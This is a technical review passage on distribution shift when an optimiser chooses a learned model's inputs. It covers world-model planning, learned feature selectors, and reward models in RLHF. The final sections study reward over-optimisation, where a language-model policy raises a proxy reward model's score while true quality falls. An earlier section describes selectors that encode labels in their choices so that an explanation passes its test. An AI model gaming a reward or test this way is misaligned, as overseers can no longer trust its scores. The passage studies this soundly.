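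The ranking of the two methods varied in other settings. With a goal 50 steps away, on-policy fine-tuning raised success in PointMaze from 70% to 96%, ahead of the adversarial method's 88%. On PushT it again left success unchanged at 16%, while adversarial fine-tuning reached 26%. When a trained network supplied the planner's initial actions, on-policy fine-tuning lowered success in all three tasks under MPC with Adam, from 84% to 82% on PushT, from 54% to 46% on PointMaze and from 32% to 22% on Wall. The adversarial method reached 90%, 56% and 48%. It also reduced the final error with either planner when a simulated robot arm arranged a rope. When the arm pushed a pile of small particles, the method improved gradient-based planning but made CEM slightly worse.

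Agrawal and colleagues conclude that both methods substantially improve the reliability of gradient-based planning. In the main comparison, under MPC with Adam, the on-policy results support this conclusion only on PointMaze. They say that on-policy fine-tuning covers the inputs the planner will produce, while adversarial fine-tuning makes the model smoother around the recorded trajectories. They also suspect that the optimisation landscape (the predicted loss as a function of the actions) is rough. That would explain why only the adversarial method helped on PushT and Wall. It fits PointMaze less well, where on-policy data raised success by 20 points at the usual distance and by 26 at the longer one.

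### The case for a rough landscape

A model can predict every outcome accurately and still mislead a planner that follows slopes. Suppose a plan has one action a, its true loss is a², and the model predicts

a² + 0.01 sin(1000a).

The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. The true slope is smaller than that between a = −5 and a = 5, so the predicted loss has about 1,600 small dips there, and gradient descent can stop in any of them. CEM compares losses, so the dips barely affect it. Fine-tuning on a few more plans would not remove the dips, because the training points would have to be closer together than the dips, which are about 0.006 apart. Training the model to give similar predictions for neighbouring inputs targets the dips directly.

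In PushT, Agrawal and colleagues compared the transition model's one-step error on recorded trajectories with its error on the planner's trajectories. The original model had higher error on the planner's. On-policy fine-tuning removed this gap, but the success rate stayed at 76%. One-step accuracy, as measured here, apparently did not limit success in PushT. In PointMaze, the same comparison was inconclusive for on-policy fine-tuning, but the success rate rose.

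CEM's success with the original PushT model also suggests that a rough loss surface was hindering gradient descent, since the model evidently contained enough information to find good plans. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam supports the same explanation, because it improved success considerably without any change to the model. Agrawal and colleagues also plotted the predicted loss over a grid of action sequences, before and after adversarial training, to show that the training smoothed it. But none of this rules out a lack of coverage, because CEM and gradient descent give the model different inputs, and it can be accurate on the plans that CEM samples but wrong on those that gradient descent constructs.

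The experiment is also a weaker test of on-policy data than it first appears. In the paper's pseudocode, the model is fine-tuned on a new dataset that contains only the corrected planner trajectories, but the text describes the method as dataset aggregation, which would normally keep the earlier data too. If the pseudocode is right, the fine-tuning set included no earlier data to help the model stay accurate on the original recordings, and the half-and-half mixture remains untested here. The error comparison would also be harder to interpret, because the difference between recorded and planned trajectories can disappear if the model gets better on the planned ones or if it gets worse on the recorded ones.

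The two methods also got different amounts of training. For PushT, the adversarial method used about 20,000 trajectories and the on-policy method used 6,000. For PointMaze, they used 2,000 and 500. Both used 1,920 for Wall, but the adversarial method went through them twice. Part of the adversarial method's advantage could therefore come from more training. The amounts differed because simulation is slow. Simulating 25 steps took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds, depending on the task, while the world model took 0.03 seconds.

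If the landscape is the problem, engineers can also change the planner instead of the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* treats the intermediate states as variables that the planner can adjust, with a soft penalty when they differ from the model's predictions. The method adds noise to these states to escape local optima. It also modifies the gradients that pass through the model, because these gradients can be oversensitive.

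Some failures can be fixed without better data or a smoother model. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang examine planners that look H steps ahead but execute only the first K before planning again. If these planners score a plan by its predicted state at step H, they judge it by a point the controller never directly reaches. Scoring it at step K instead repaired performance on PushT and on a two-room navigation task. Agrawal and colleagues' planner already gave some weight to every intermediate state, so this mistake probably does not explain their results. But because the scoring rule can also cause failures, a low success rate alone is poor evidence that the world model needs retraining.

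### The case for missing data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute hallucination almost entirely to poor data coverage. They define *hallucination* as a predicted video that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated control tasks, from robot arms to arcade games, and held out 10 others.

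They describe three forms of hallucination. The encoder and decoder can misread the scene, for instance by showing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. The transition model can ignore the action, or a long prediction can drift into impossible events, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. Three warning signs, all computed from the model itself, had rank correlations of around 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of its predictions. One is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again.

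Rebalancing the existing data helped a little. The 20 tasks with the fewest frames made up 0.7% of the corpus, so sampling all tasks equally often gave them roughly fourteen times more weight. After extra training with this sampling, predictions on held-out data improved by 0.88 decibels over a model without it, and all three warning signs fell.

Other results in the same paper fit the coverage explanation less well. Hansen and Wang tested how well various signals identified predictions that had drifted so far that repeating the last frame would have been as good. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the amount of motion in the scene scored 0.927. Distance to the nearest training data, a much more direct measure of coverage, scored 0.731, and the number of training frames for the task scored 0.534. For detecting predictions that ignored the actions, distance and motion were about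 equal, at 0.814 and 0.803. These measures of coverage are crude and could miss the gaps that matter, but scenes with a lot of motion may also be harder to predict however much data the model has seen.

In the main experiment, the model was fine-tuned on 50 trajectories per task from different sources. CEM then planned with the fine-tuned model, and Hansen and Wang scaled the scores to between 0 and 1. In the table, prediction quality is the improvement in decibels over repeating the last frame, measured on the new tasks.

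| Source of fine-tuning data | Prediction quality, new tasks | Planning score, new tasks | Planning score, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| No-op (all actions zero) | +0.7 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

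A policy that acted at random, with no planning at all, scored 0.118 on the new tasks.

The sources that cover useful behaviour did best on the new tasks, as the coverage explanation predicts. An expert visits the states that a good plan will visit, while random actions may never get near the goal. The curiosity source did nearly as well as the expert without any demonstrations. It used CEM to find action sequences with a high value for one of the warning signs, then executed them in the simulator to collect data where the model was likely to be wrong.

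But fine-tuning on random or no-op data made planning worse than no fine-tuning, even though it made the model's predictions far more accurate. Before fine-tuning, the model could hardly represent the new scenes, and its predictions were far worse than a still image, yet planning with it scored more than twice as high as random actions. Fine-tuning on random data made predictions almost as good as fine-tuning on expert data did, but the planning scores were 0.228 for random data and 0.362 for expert data, so accuracy on the test videos clearly doesn't explain the difference.

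One possible explanation is the planner's starting point. CEM ran only three rounds of 32 candidates each, and it centred its first candidates on the suggestions of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning also updated this policy, random actions would make its suggestions worse, however accurate the world model had become, and expert data would improve them. The reward predictor may also have become less accurate, since random trajectories contain few successes. Results on the familiar tasks are some evidence against this explanation, because every data source raised the score there, even no-op data.

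Noise could explain some of the puzzling results. Each score is an average over 30 episodes, three per task. If the scores for a given task vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.08. The fall from 0.276 to 0.228 with random data is smaller than this standard error. The 0.2 gap between no-op and expert data is more convincing. On the familiar tasks, the combined data did worse than every individual source except random actions, which is hard to explain except by chance or interference between sources. The combined data's lead on the new tasks may be due to its larger quantity, since it pools sources that each contributed 50 trajectories per task.

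None of these data came from the planner performing the task. The curiosity data came from the same type of planner, but its objective was to provoke errors rather than earn reward. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of new data matters a great deal in an unfamiliar environment, but not whether fine-tuning on the task planner's own trajectories would have beaten 50 expert demonstrations.

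### Training on the model's own predictions

The planner's actions are one source of unfamiliar inputs, and the transition model's own errors are another. After the first step of a plan, the model takes its previous prediction as input, and real trajectories do not contain these slightly wrong states. This is why Talvitie's spaceship model failed when the bullseyes began to move.

*Hallucinated replay*, which Talvitie proposed in 2014, adds such states to the training data. It runs the model alongside a real trajectory with the same actions and trains it to predict the next real state from its own current state. In the spaceship game, the input is a screen with a distorted target and the label is the correct next screen, so the model learns to correct the distortion. Data as Demonstrator, by Venkatraman and colleagues in 2015, applied the same idea to time series, following DAgger but with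 the recorded series as the expert. After each round, the algorithm pairs the model's predicted states with the recorded states that should come next, adds these pairs to the dataset and retrains the model.

As in scheduled sampling, the label is not what would really follow from the model's mistaken state. Here it works as a correction back to the recorded path. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, explains when this helps planning. Let h_t be the probability that the model, starting from its own state at step t, fails to predict the next real state. If the real system is deterministic and the simulated actions do not depend on the state, the average error in the predicted value of a rollout of T steps is at most

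2M × Σ γᵗ h_t, summed over t = 1 to T − 1,

where M is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount, and the reward function is known. The older bound uses the error e_t from real states, and its multiplier for each step is (γᵗ − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) instead of γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, T = 15 and an error rate of 1% at every step, the bounds are about 0.14M and 0.81M. Errors from the model's own states are usually more frequent than errors from real ones, so the comparison is rarely this favourable, but the newer bound is never the looser of the two. The restriction on actions matters because a policy that reacts to the state would act differently in the model and in the real system, and the recorded next state would no longer be the right target. A learned reward function faces the same impossible states.

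Li, Krause and Hutter brought rollout training to four-legged robots with their Robotic World Model. The model reads 32 recorded steps of joint positions, velocities and similar measurements, then predicts the next 8 steps, feeding each prediction back in as input. Training compares all 8 predictions with the recording. The alternative, *teacher forcing*, gives the model the true state at every step. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the model and tested both kinds of training on ten 20-second recordings of one robot, holding out each recording once.

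At 368 steps, or a little over 7 seconds, the teacher-forced model's error was 5.9 times as large as the rollout-trained model's. The rollout-trained model had the lower error in all ten held-out recordings. If neither method were better, ten results in the same direction would occur about once in 500 experiments. The ratio slightly overstates the advantage of rollout training, because the teacher-forced model's predictions were no longer useful by that point. On two held-out recordings, its error was 3.8 and the rollout-trained model's was 0.54, while always predicting the average state would have given 0.94.

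Teacher forcing did slightly better at predicting one step ahead, with a lower error over 300 short windows. Only six of the ten recordings agreed, so this result is less certain, but it is expected because teacher forcing trains on exactly that task. A small example shows how rollout training can lose a little one-step accuracy and still predict better over longer horizons. Suppose a system moves from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, and the model can only multiply the current state by a constant k. Teacher forcing fits the two steps separately and gives k = 0.56. Rollout training fits the whole rollout from 1 and gives k ≈ 0.577. With rollout training, the total squared one-step error is slightly higher, at 0.0184 instead of 0.0180, but the error two steps ahead falls from about 0.086 to 0.067.

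Singh trained no policy and took all the actions from the recordings, so the experiment covers only half of the planning problem. Rollout training taught the model to cope with its own errors under familiar behaviour, but the experiment did not test actions that only a planner would choose. The data amounted to 0.13% of the original study's budget and came from one robot with one gait on flat ground. Rollout training greatly reduced the long-range errors of a simple feedforward network and a transformer, but both still did worse than predicting the average state.

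The same reproduction is relevant to a defence that several systems use, penalising plans where an ensemble of models disagrees. In the released Robotic World Model ensemble, disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but the errors were 8.3 times larger than the disagreement even at one step. Engineers could therefore use disagreement to decide where to collect new data, much as Hansen and Wang's curiosity source does, but not to estimate how wrong the model is. Singh also found that the released evaluation code fed the model each action one step late, which raised its one-step error by 55%. Fine-tuning on new data should not be the remedy for this mismatch between training and testing.

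### Reconciling coverage and landscape

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, partly because their experiments involve different shifts. Agrawal and colleagues kept the environment fixed and let the planner search for unusual actions. Hansen and Wang moved the model to environments it had never seen, and much of the damage was in the encoder. On the new tasks, fine-tuning only the transition model on random data left predictions about 11 decibels worse than a repeated frame. Fine-tuning the encoder and decoder as well made them 2.7 decibels better. In PushT, CEM planned well with a frozen encoder, so the frozen encoder was not the obstacle there.

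CEM ranks candidate plans by their predicted outcomes, so it mostly needs those outcomes to be right in the region it samples. Gradient descent also needs their slopes to be right. More data can fix both in principle, because a model that matched the simulator at every input would also match its slopes. With a limited number of trajectories, though, fine-tuning can make the outcomes accurate long before it makes the slopes reliable. In this sense a rough landscape is a coverage problem at a very fine scale, and adding whole trajectories is an inefficient way to solve it. Adversarial training adds inputs very close to the recorded ones, but it assumes that their outcomes are nearly the same. This assumption may fail where a small change matters, such as whether the agent touches the block.

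PointMaze may be the task where the training data lacked ordinary coverage. The recordings came from random behaviour, which rarely produces purposeful paths across a maze, and the gap between predicted and true loss grew during planning. On-policy data should help in that situation, and it did. This explanation is a guess from one task, and the paper does not test it.

A direct test would fine-tune four copies of one world model, each on the same amount of a different kind of data: the planner's trajectories alone, an even mix of those trajectories and the original recordings, adversarially shifted recordings, and broad exploration. Gradient-based planning and CEM would then each use all four models. If poor data coverage limits planning, the even mix should shrink the gap between model and simulator and raise success with both planners. If the loss landscape limits planning, adversarial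 training should help gradient descent much more than CEM, and fine-tuning on the planner's trajectories should improve predictions but not plans. Researchers would also need to measure the slopes of the loss by changing single actions slightly in the simulator and checking whether the model predicts the same change in loss.

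## Experiments on predictors whose inputs are chosen by a learned selector

Guidelines for patients with chest pain recommend starting with laboratory tests and considering imaging or invasive tests afterwards, an example from *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026). In *active feature acquisition*, a learned policy, or selector, chooses each test in turn and decides when to stop. A classifier then diagnoses the patient from the results so far.

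The classifier must handle any combination of known and missing results. Its input usually contains a placeholder, such as 0, for each missing result, and a *mask* that marks which results are known. The usual *random-mask pre-training* hides results at random, whereas the selector determines the mask at deployment. Aronsson and colleagues describe the main alternative, training the classifier on the subsets of results that the policy picks while it is learning. This on-policy data is unusually easy to generate because the training records contain every result, which a training program can reveal when the policy orders it, and the diagnosis, which serves as the label.

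### Why the shift should be harmless

Covert, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, proved that the best classifier is the same for every policy that sees only the results it has acquired. Let x_S be the visible results, y the diagnosis, and g(S, x_S) the probability that the policy reveals exactly the set S to the classifier when those results are x_S. The policy knows nothing else about the patient, so g cannot depend on y or on the hidden results. Therefore

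P(y | x_S, policy chose S) = P(y, x_S) g(S, x_S) / [P(x_S) g(S, x_S)] = P(y | x_S).

The policy affects how often each input occurs, but g cancels out of the correct prediction.

Suppose there are two tests, A and B, and the four combinations of results are equally common. The disease rate is 10% if both are negative, 30% if only A is positive, 50% if only B is positive and 90% if both are positive. The policy always orders A, and orders B only if A is positive, so half of all patients reach the classifier with a negative A and no B. If pre-training hides each test independently with probability 1/2, this input makes up only an eighth of the pre-training examples, so its density ratio is 4. But the correct prediction for it is 30%, the average of 10% and 50%, in both pre-training and deployment, because the policy skips B without knowing its result.

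A classifier flexible enough to learn the right prediction for every input therefore needs no fine-tuning, but a more limited one may. Suppose the classifier starts from a base rate, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each visible test depending on its result, and ignores hidden tests. If we fit it by least squares to the random masks, its base rate is 45% and its prediction moves by 15 points for A and 25 for B. If we fit it to the subsets the policy chooses, its prediction moves by 30 points for B.

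| Input to the classifier | True disease rate | Trained on random masks | Fine-tuned on the policy's subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negative, B hidden | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A positive, B negative | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| A positive, B positive | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| A hidden, B negative | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| A hidden, B positive | 70% | 70% | 75% |

Fine-tuning removes the errors on the first three inputs, the only ones this policy produces, and creates errors on the last two. With an extra term for the combination of A and B, the classifier could fit all five inputs, and fine-tuning would change nothing.

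Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, measured how much performance drops when one network has to handle every subset of features. They used three synthetic datasets with 11 features, few enough to train a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets. They compared these specialists with a single network trained on random masks, using the subsets picked by four selectors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On one dataset the single network scored between 0.011 and 0.027 lower than the specialists, and on the other two the difference was at most 0.005. Random-mask training therefore lowered performance very little with so few features, but real problems can have hundreds, too many to train a specialist for every subset.

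The choice of random masks also matters more as the number of features grows. For an image of 784 pixels, hiding each pixel with a probability of up to 90% leaves at least 78 visible on average, so the classifier would almost never train on images with 50 or fewer visible. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of acquisition methods on 13 datasets, used hiding probabilities of 75% to 99% for such images, which leaves between 8 and 196 pixels visible on average. This brings the number of visible features closer to the number a policy will acquire, without running any policy.

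### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

The simplest approach is to pre-train the classifier on random masks and then freeze it. The selector then trains with a fixed classifier, and several selectors can share it. Schütz and colleagues used a shared classifier of this kind for their main results, because otherwise they could not tell whether a method chose better features or just predicted better from them.

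Covert and colleagues pre-train the classifier on random subsets and then train it jointly with the selector. During joint training, the selector picks features one at a time, the classifier predicts after each pick, and the prediction error updates both networks. They found that this worked better than starting both networks from scratch, since an untrained classifier cannot indicate which features are useful. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, also learn both to select features and to predict from arbitrary subsets. The version of their method in *AFABench* pre-trains the classifier and then, during joint training, initially picks a random feature 5% of the time, so the training inputs come from a mixture of roll-in policies dominated by the learned selector.

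The main evidence for using the policy's own subsets comes from an experiment by Covert and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the selector reveals one pixel at a time. They compared their usual joint training with a version that generated its training subsets at random.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy, policy's own subsets | Accuracy, random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.5% | 57.8% |
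| 20 | 95.0% | 81.9% |
| 40 | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 88.3% |

In theory both versions have the same optimum, so the gap of 9 to 13 points must come from limited capacity or imperfect training. Because the random subsets replaced the training data of both networks, the selector may have learned to pick worse pixels, the classifier may have learned to predict less accurately from them, or both.

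Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, tested all three sources of training data: random subsets only, random subsets followed by the selector's own, and the selector's own from the start. Their selector asks questions about an input, such as whether a bird has a certain wing colour or what one patch of an image looks like. For random training, they draw the number of answers to reveal, with every number equally likely, then draw the questions. With 676 patches, only about 7.5% of these examples contain 50 answers or fewer, although a good selector should gather most of the useful information in those early stages.

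On most datasets, adding the selector's own subsets gave higher accuracy for the same number of questions. Training on them from the start usually ended slightly better still, but it was much slower, because the selector has to run once for every question in a training example, whereas random subsets need no selector. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore treat random pre-training as a way to save computation. On two sets of natural images, they trained for 500 passes through the data on random subsets and only 100 on the selector's own. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) uses the same two stages and gives a stronger reason for random pre-training: an untrained selector may choose poor questions, which hurts training.

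Schütz and colleagues also had problems at the start of training with methods based on reinforcement learning. Opportunistic Learning originally had no separate pre-training stage. Its rewards depend on the classifier's predictions, and most of the training time was spent waiting for the classifier to improve, so they added pre-training. JAFA already pre-trained its classifier, but accuracy often fell when joint training began. Schütz and colleagues suggest delaying joint training until the selector explores less. Apparently, a classifier can lose some of what it learned in pre-training if it then trains on subsets chosen by a selector that has not yet learned anything.

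### Does fine-tuning the classifier itself help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of fine-tuning the classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues and Covert and colleagues both retrained the selector and classifier together. Comparisons between whole methods are even harder to interpret. Covert and colleagues tested two rival methods whose classifiers had trained only on random subsets, and both had a lower AUROC than the jointly trained method on all six tabular datasets. On a spam dataset, the rivals scored 86.6 and 89.0 out of 100, against 93.9 for the jointly trained method. But the rivals also used different rules for choosing features than the jointly trained method did.

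*AFABench* comes closest to isolating the effect of training a classifier jointly with its selector. After each run of a selector, Schütz and colleagues recorded the predictions of the shared frozen classifier and of the method's own classifier, if it had one. For the methods of Covert and of Gadgil, which train their own classifier jointly with the selector, both classifiers have two hidden layers of the same size on tabular data. When the number of features to acquire is fixed, both also receive the same features, so a difference in accuracy would mostly reflect how they were trained.

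The results were broadly consistent whichever classifier made the predictions. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning does not greatly change performance on these datasets. Schütz and colleagues were describing how the methods compared with one another, which does not show how much each gained from its own classifier. They also trained the shared, frozen classifier on the first of five random splits of each dataset. If they then used it on all five, it had already seen many of the test cases in the other four, which would inflate its measured performance.

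The exception was EDDI, whose own classifier did poorly on some datasets. EDDI never trains that classifier on the selector's subsets, so this result isn't evidence about fine-tuning. A poor classifier can also lead EDDI to choose worse features, because EDDI uses a classifier to estimate how informative each feature would be. When it used the more accurate shared classifier for this, it usually chose better features.

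An experiment could train one selector, freeze it and record the feature subsets it picks. Three copies of the pre-trained classifier would then make predictions from those subsets: one unchanged, one trained further on random masks, and one trained for equally long on the selector's subsets. The second copy is needed because any extra training might help. If the harmless-shift argument holds in practice, the third copy should predict only slightly better than the second when there are few features or the network is large. The difference should be greater when there are many features and the network is small.

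### When the selector sees the whole input

The argument fails if the selector uses information that it doesn't pass to the classifier. In the example of tests A and B, a selector might receive both results but pass on only one: A if B is negative, and B if B is positive. A negative A with no B would then mean that both tests were negative, so the disease rate for this input would be 10%, not 30%. Fine-tuning would teach the classifier to predict 10%. If a hospital then used that classifier with a policy that orders A first, the classifier would predict a 10% risk after a negative A, when the actual risk is 30%.

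Learned selectors are common in research on explaining classifiers. L2X and INVASE, two methods that Jethani and colleagues examined, look at a complete input and select the few features that supposedly matter for its label, and a predictor then recovers the label from those features alone. Both methods train the selector and predictor together, so the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of features. In a digit image, the selector could recognise a 3 and reveal a particular pixel for it, and the predictor could learn that this pixel means "3" whatever its brightness. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes (MNIST has 784 pixels and ten digits), the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never needs more than one.

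To detect such codes, they built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on images in which each pixel is hidden with probability 1/2. They also built REAL-X, in which the selector sees the whole image but the predictor trains only on random subsets of its pixels. A control method, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Predictor trained on | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
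|---|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | Selector's subsets | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Selector's subsets | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Selector's subsets | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A predictor that saw every pixel reached 97.8% accuracy. L2X came within two points of this with a single pixel, whose brightness alone could not identify ten digits so reliably. The most informative comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, which differ mainly in the predictor's training data. They look equally good when scored with their own predictors, but are 30 points apart when scored with EVAL-X.

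The exact EVAL-X scores deserve some caution because EVAL-X also faces a distribution shift. It trained on images with about 392 visible pixels, so an image with one visible pixel is far outside its training distribution. The result for INVASE suggests that this shift affects the scores. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE tended to select the same pixels for every digit, which leaves little room to encode the digit in the choice of pixels, yet its accuracy still fell by 43 points. REAL-X lost 7 points even though its predictor, like EVAL-X, trained on random subsets. Its selector had probably learned to exploit errors specific to that predictor, as a planner does with a world model.

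The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. With two classes of about equal size and 300 test images, neither EVAL-X score is clearly better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

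Joint training can also lead the selector to omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Cardiac imaging predicts the patient's risk when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. A jointly trained selector can leave troponin out because its choice of scan already reveals to the predictor whether troponin was abnormal. In synthetic data with such a branching feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the joint methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

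### Why the remedy uses random subsets

Random masks prevent the code because they are drawn independently of the image, so the position of a visible pixel carries no information about the digit. The predictor can learn only from what the pixel shows, and a selector trained against it has to reveal features that are informative in themselves. Jethani and colleagues found little difference between training the predictor first and freezing it and training it alongside the selector, as long as it saw only random subsets. The AUROC was 0.778 and 0.774 on one synthetic dataset, and the differences on the other two were just as small.

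Fine-tuning on the selector's subsets would undo this protection. ROAR, an earlier method for testing explanations, retrains a predictor on the selected features so that the training and test inputs match. This makes the predictor more accurate, but Jethani and colleagues point out that it can also learn to read a prediction that the selector has encoded in its choice of features. A selector that cheats in this way then passes the test.

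A selector can still skew predictions when the predictor is trained on random subsets. A patient with a negative A and a positive B has a 50% risk. A predictor trained on random masks will predict 30% if the selector reveals only A, and 70% if it reveals only B. Both predictions are correct given the visible result, but a selector with access to both results can determine the prediction by choosing which result to reveal.

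### Records in which doctors chose the tests

A doctor is also a selector who sees more than the record contains. If doctors skip test B for patients who look well, and nobody records how the patients looked, a missing result for B is a sign of health. A classifier trained on these records learns to use that sign, which disappears once a policy orders the tests. Hiding more results at random does not help, because it cannot supply results for tests the doctors never ordered.

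Kobayashi and colleagues give three conditions under which one can still learn from such records how informative a test would be. First, given the results already recorded, the doctor's decision to order the test must be unrelated to what the test would show. Second, given the test's result and the earlier results, that decision must be unrelated to the diagnosis. Third, every test must have had some chance of being ordered after every combination of earlier results. A predictor can then learn the correct prediction from the patients who had the test.

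The third condition is hard to meet because guidelines often rule out certain tests for certain patients. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the condition need not hold for situations that never arise. During training, they also prevent their policy from selecting results that are missing from the patient's record, so it never has to learn from unmeasured values.

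## Experiments on reward models and value functions scoring a changing policy

A test-ordering policy is usually rewarded for correct diagnoses, which steers it away from inputs on which the classifier fails. A policy trained to raise a learned score, like a planner searching a flawed dynamics model, instead moves towards inputs that the scorer overrates.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

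Training a language model against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score of its responses, but their true quality improves only for a while and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this pattern *over-optimisation*. Measuring it with human ratings would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

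They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- picking the best of n responses: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the gain from optimisation and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking the best of about 148 responses. Picking from 60,000 would lower the score to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

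Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. A response with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The proxy overstates the gold score of these responses, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

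A penalty on KL divergence, the usual way to restrain the policy, did not solve the problem in this experiment. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. A single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better than one pass over the original set, but four passes over the original set gave no improvement.

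How far more data of the original kind can help is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, so the policy can at best pick the highest of about 2pM draws. Its average gain over the original policy is therefore at most

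σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1, the limit is about 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, an increase of only 38% for a thousand times as much data.

The independence assumption is strong, because real reward models generalise between similar responses, but the experiments agreed with the predicted growth. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all from one fixed policy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparisons come from a policy that is already improving.

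### Retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of such retraining. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and α and β stay the same. The gold score is then

k × (d/k)[α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so returns diminish quickly. The calculation also assumes that any harm to the policy from training on one reward model, however severe, does not carry over to the next round.

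*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of iterated RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. A new reward model was trained on the labelled pairs, and the policy was then trained against it. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

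The experiments compared three ways to build the training set: the latest round's comparisons alone, all comparisons so far, or a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round. In these runs, each round restarted the policy from its original checkpoint, a model trained on example responses. All three methods greatly improved on the first round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the gold scores of the first round's policy fell below zero, while those of later rounds' policies stayed positive. Pooling all the data worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

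Training on only the latest comparisons kept the amount of data and the policy's starting point fixed, so the improvement over the first round suggests that on-policy data are valuable in themselves. The equal-share sample did only slightly better than the latest data. The pooled set also had equal shares from every round, but by the fourth round it contained four times as many comparisons, so its advantage over the sample must come from its size. Size may matter unusually much here, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

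Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling old data. Averaging the smaller reward models' scores or weights did no better than using the latest model. By the fourth round, averaging the larger models' scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data.

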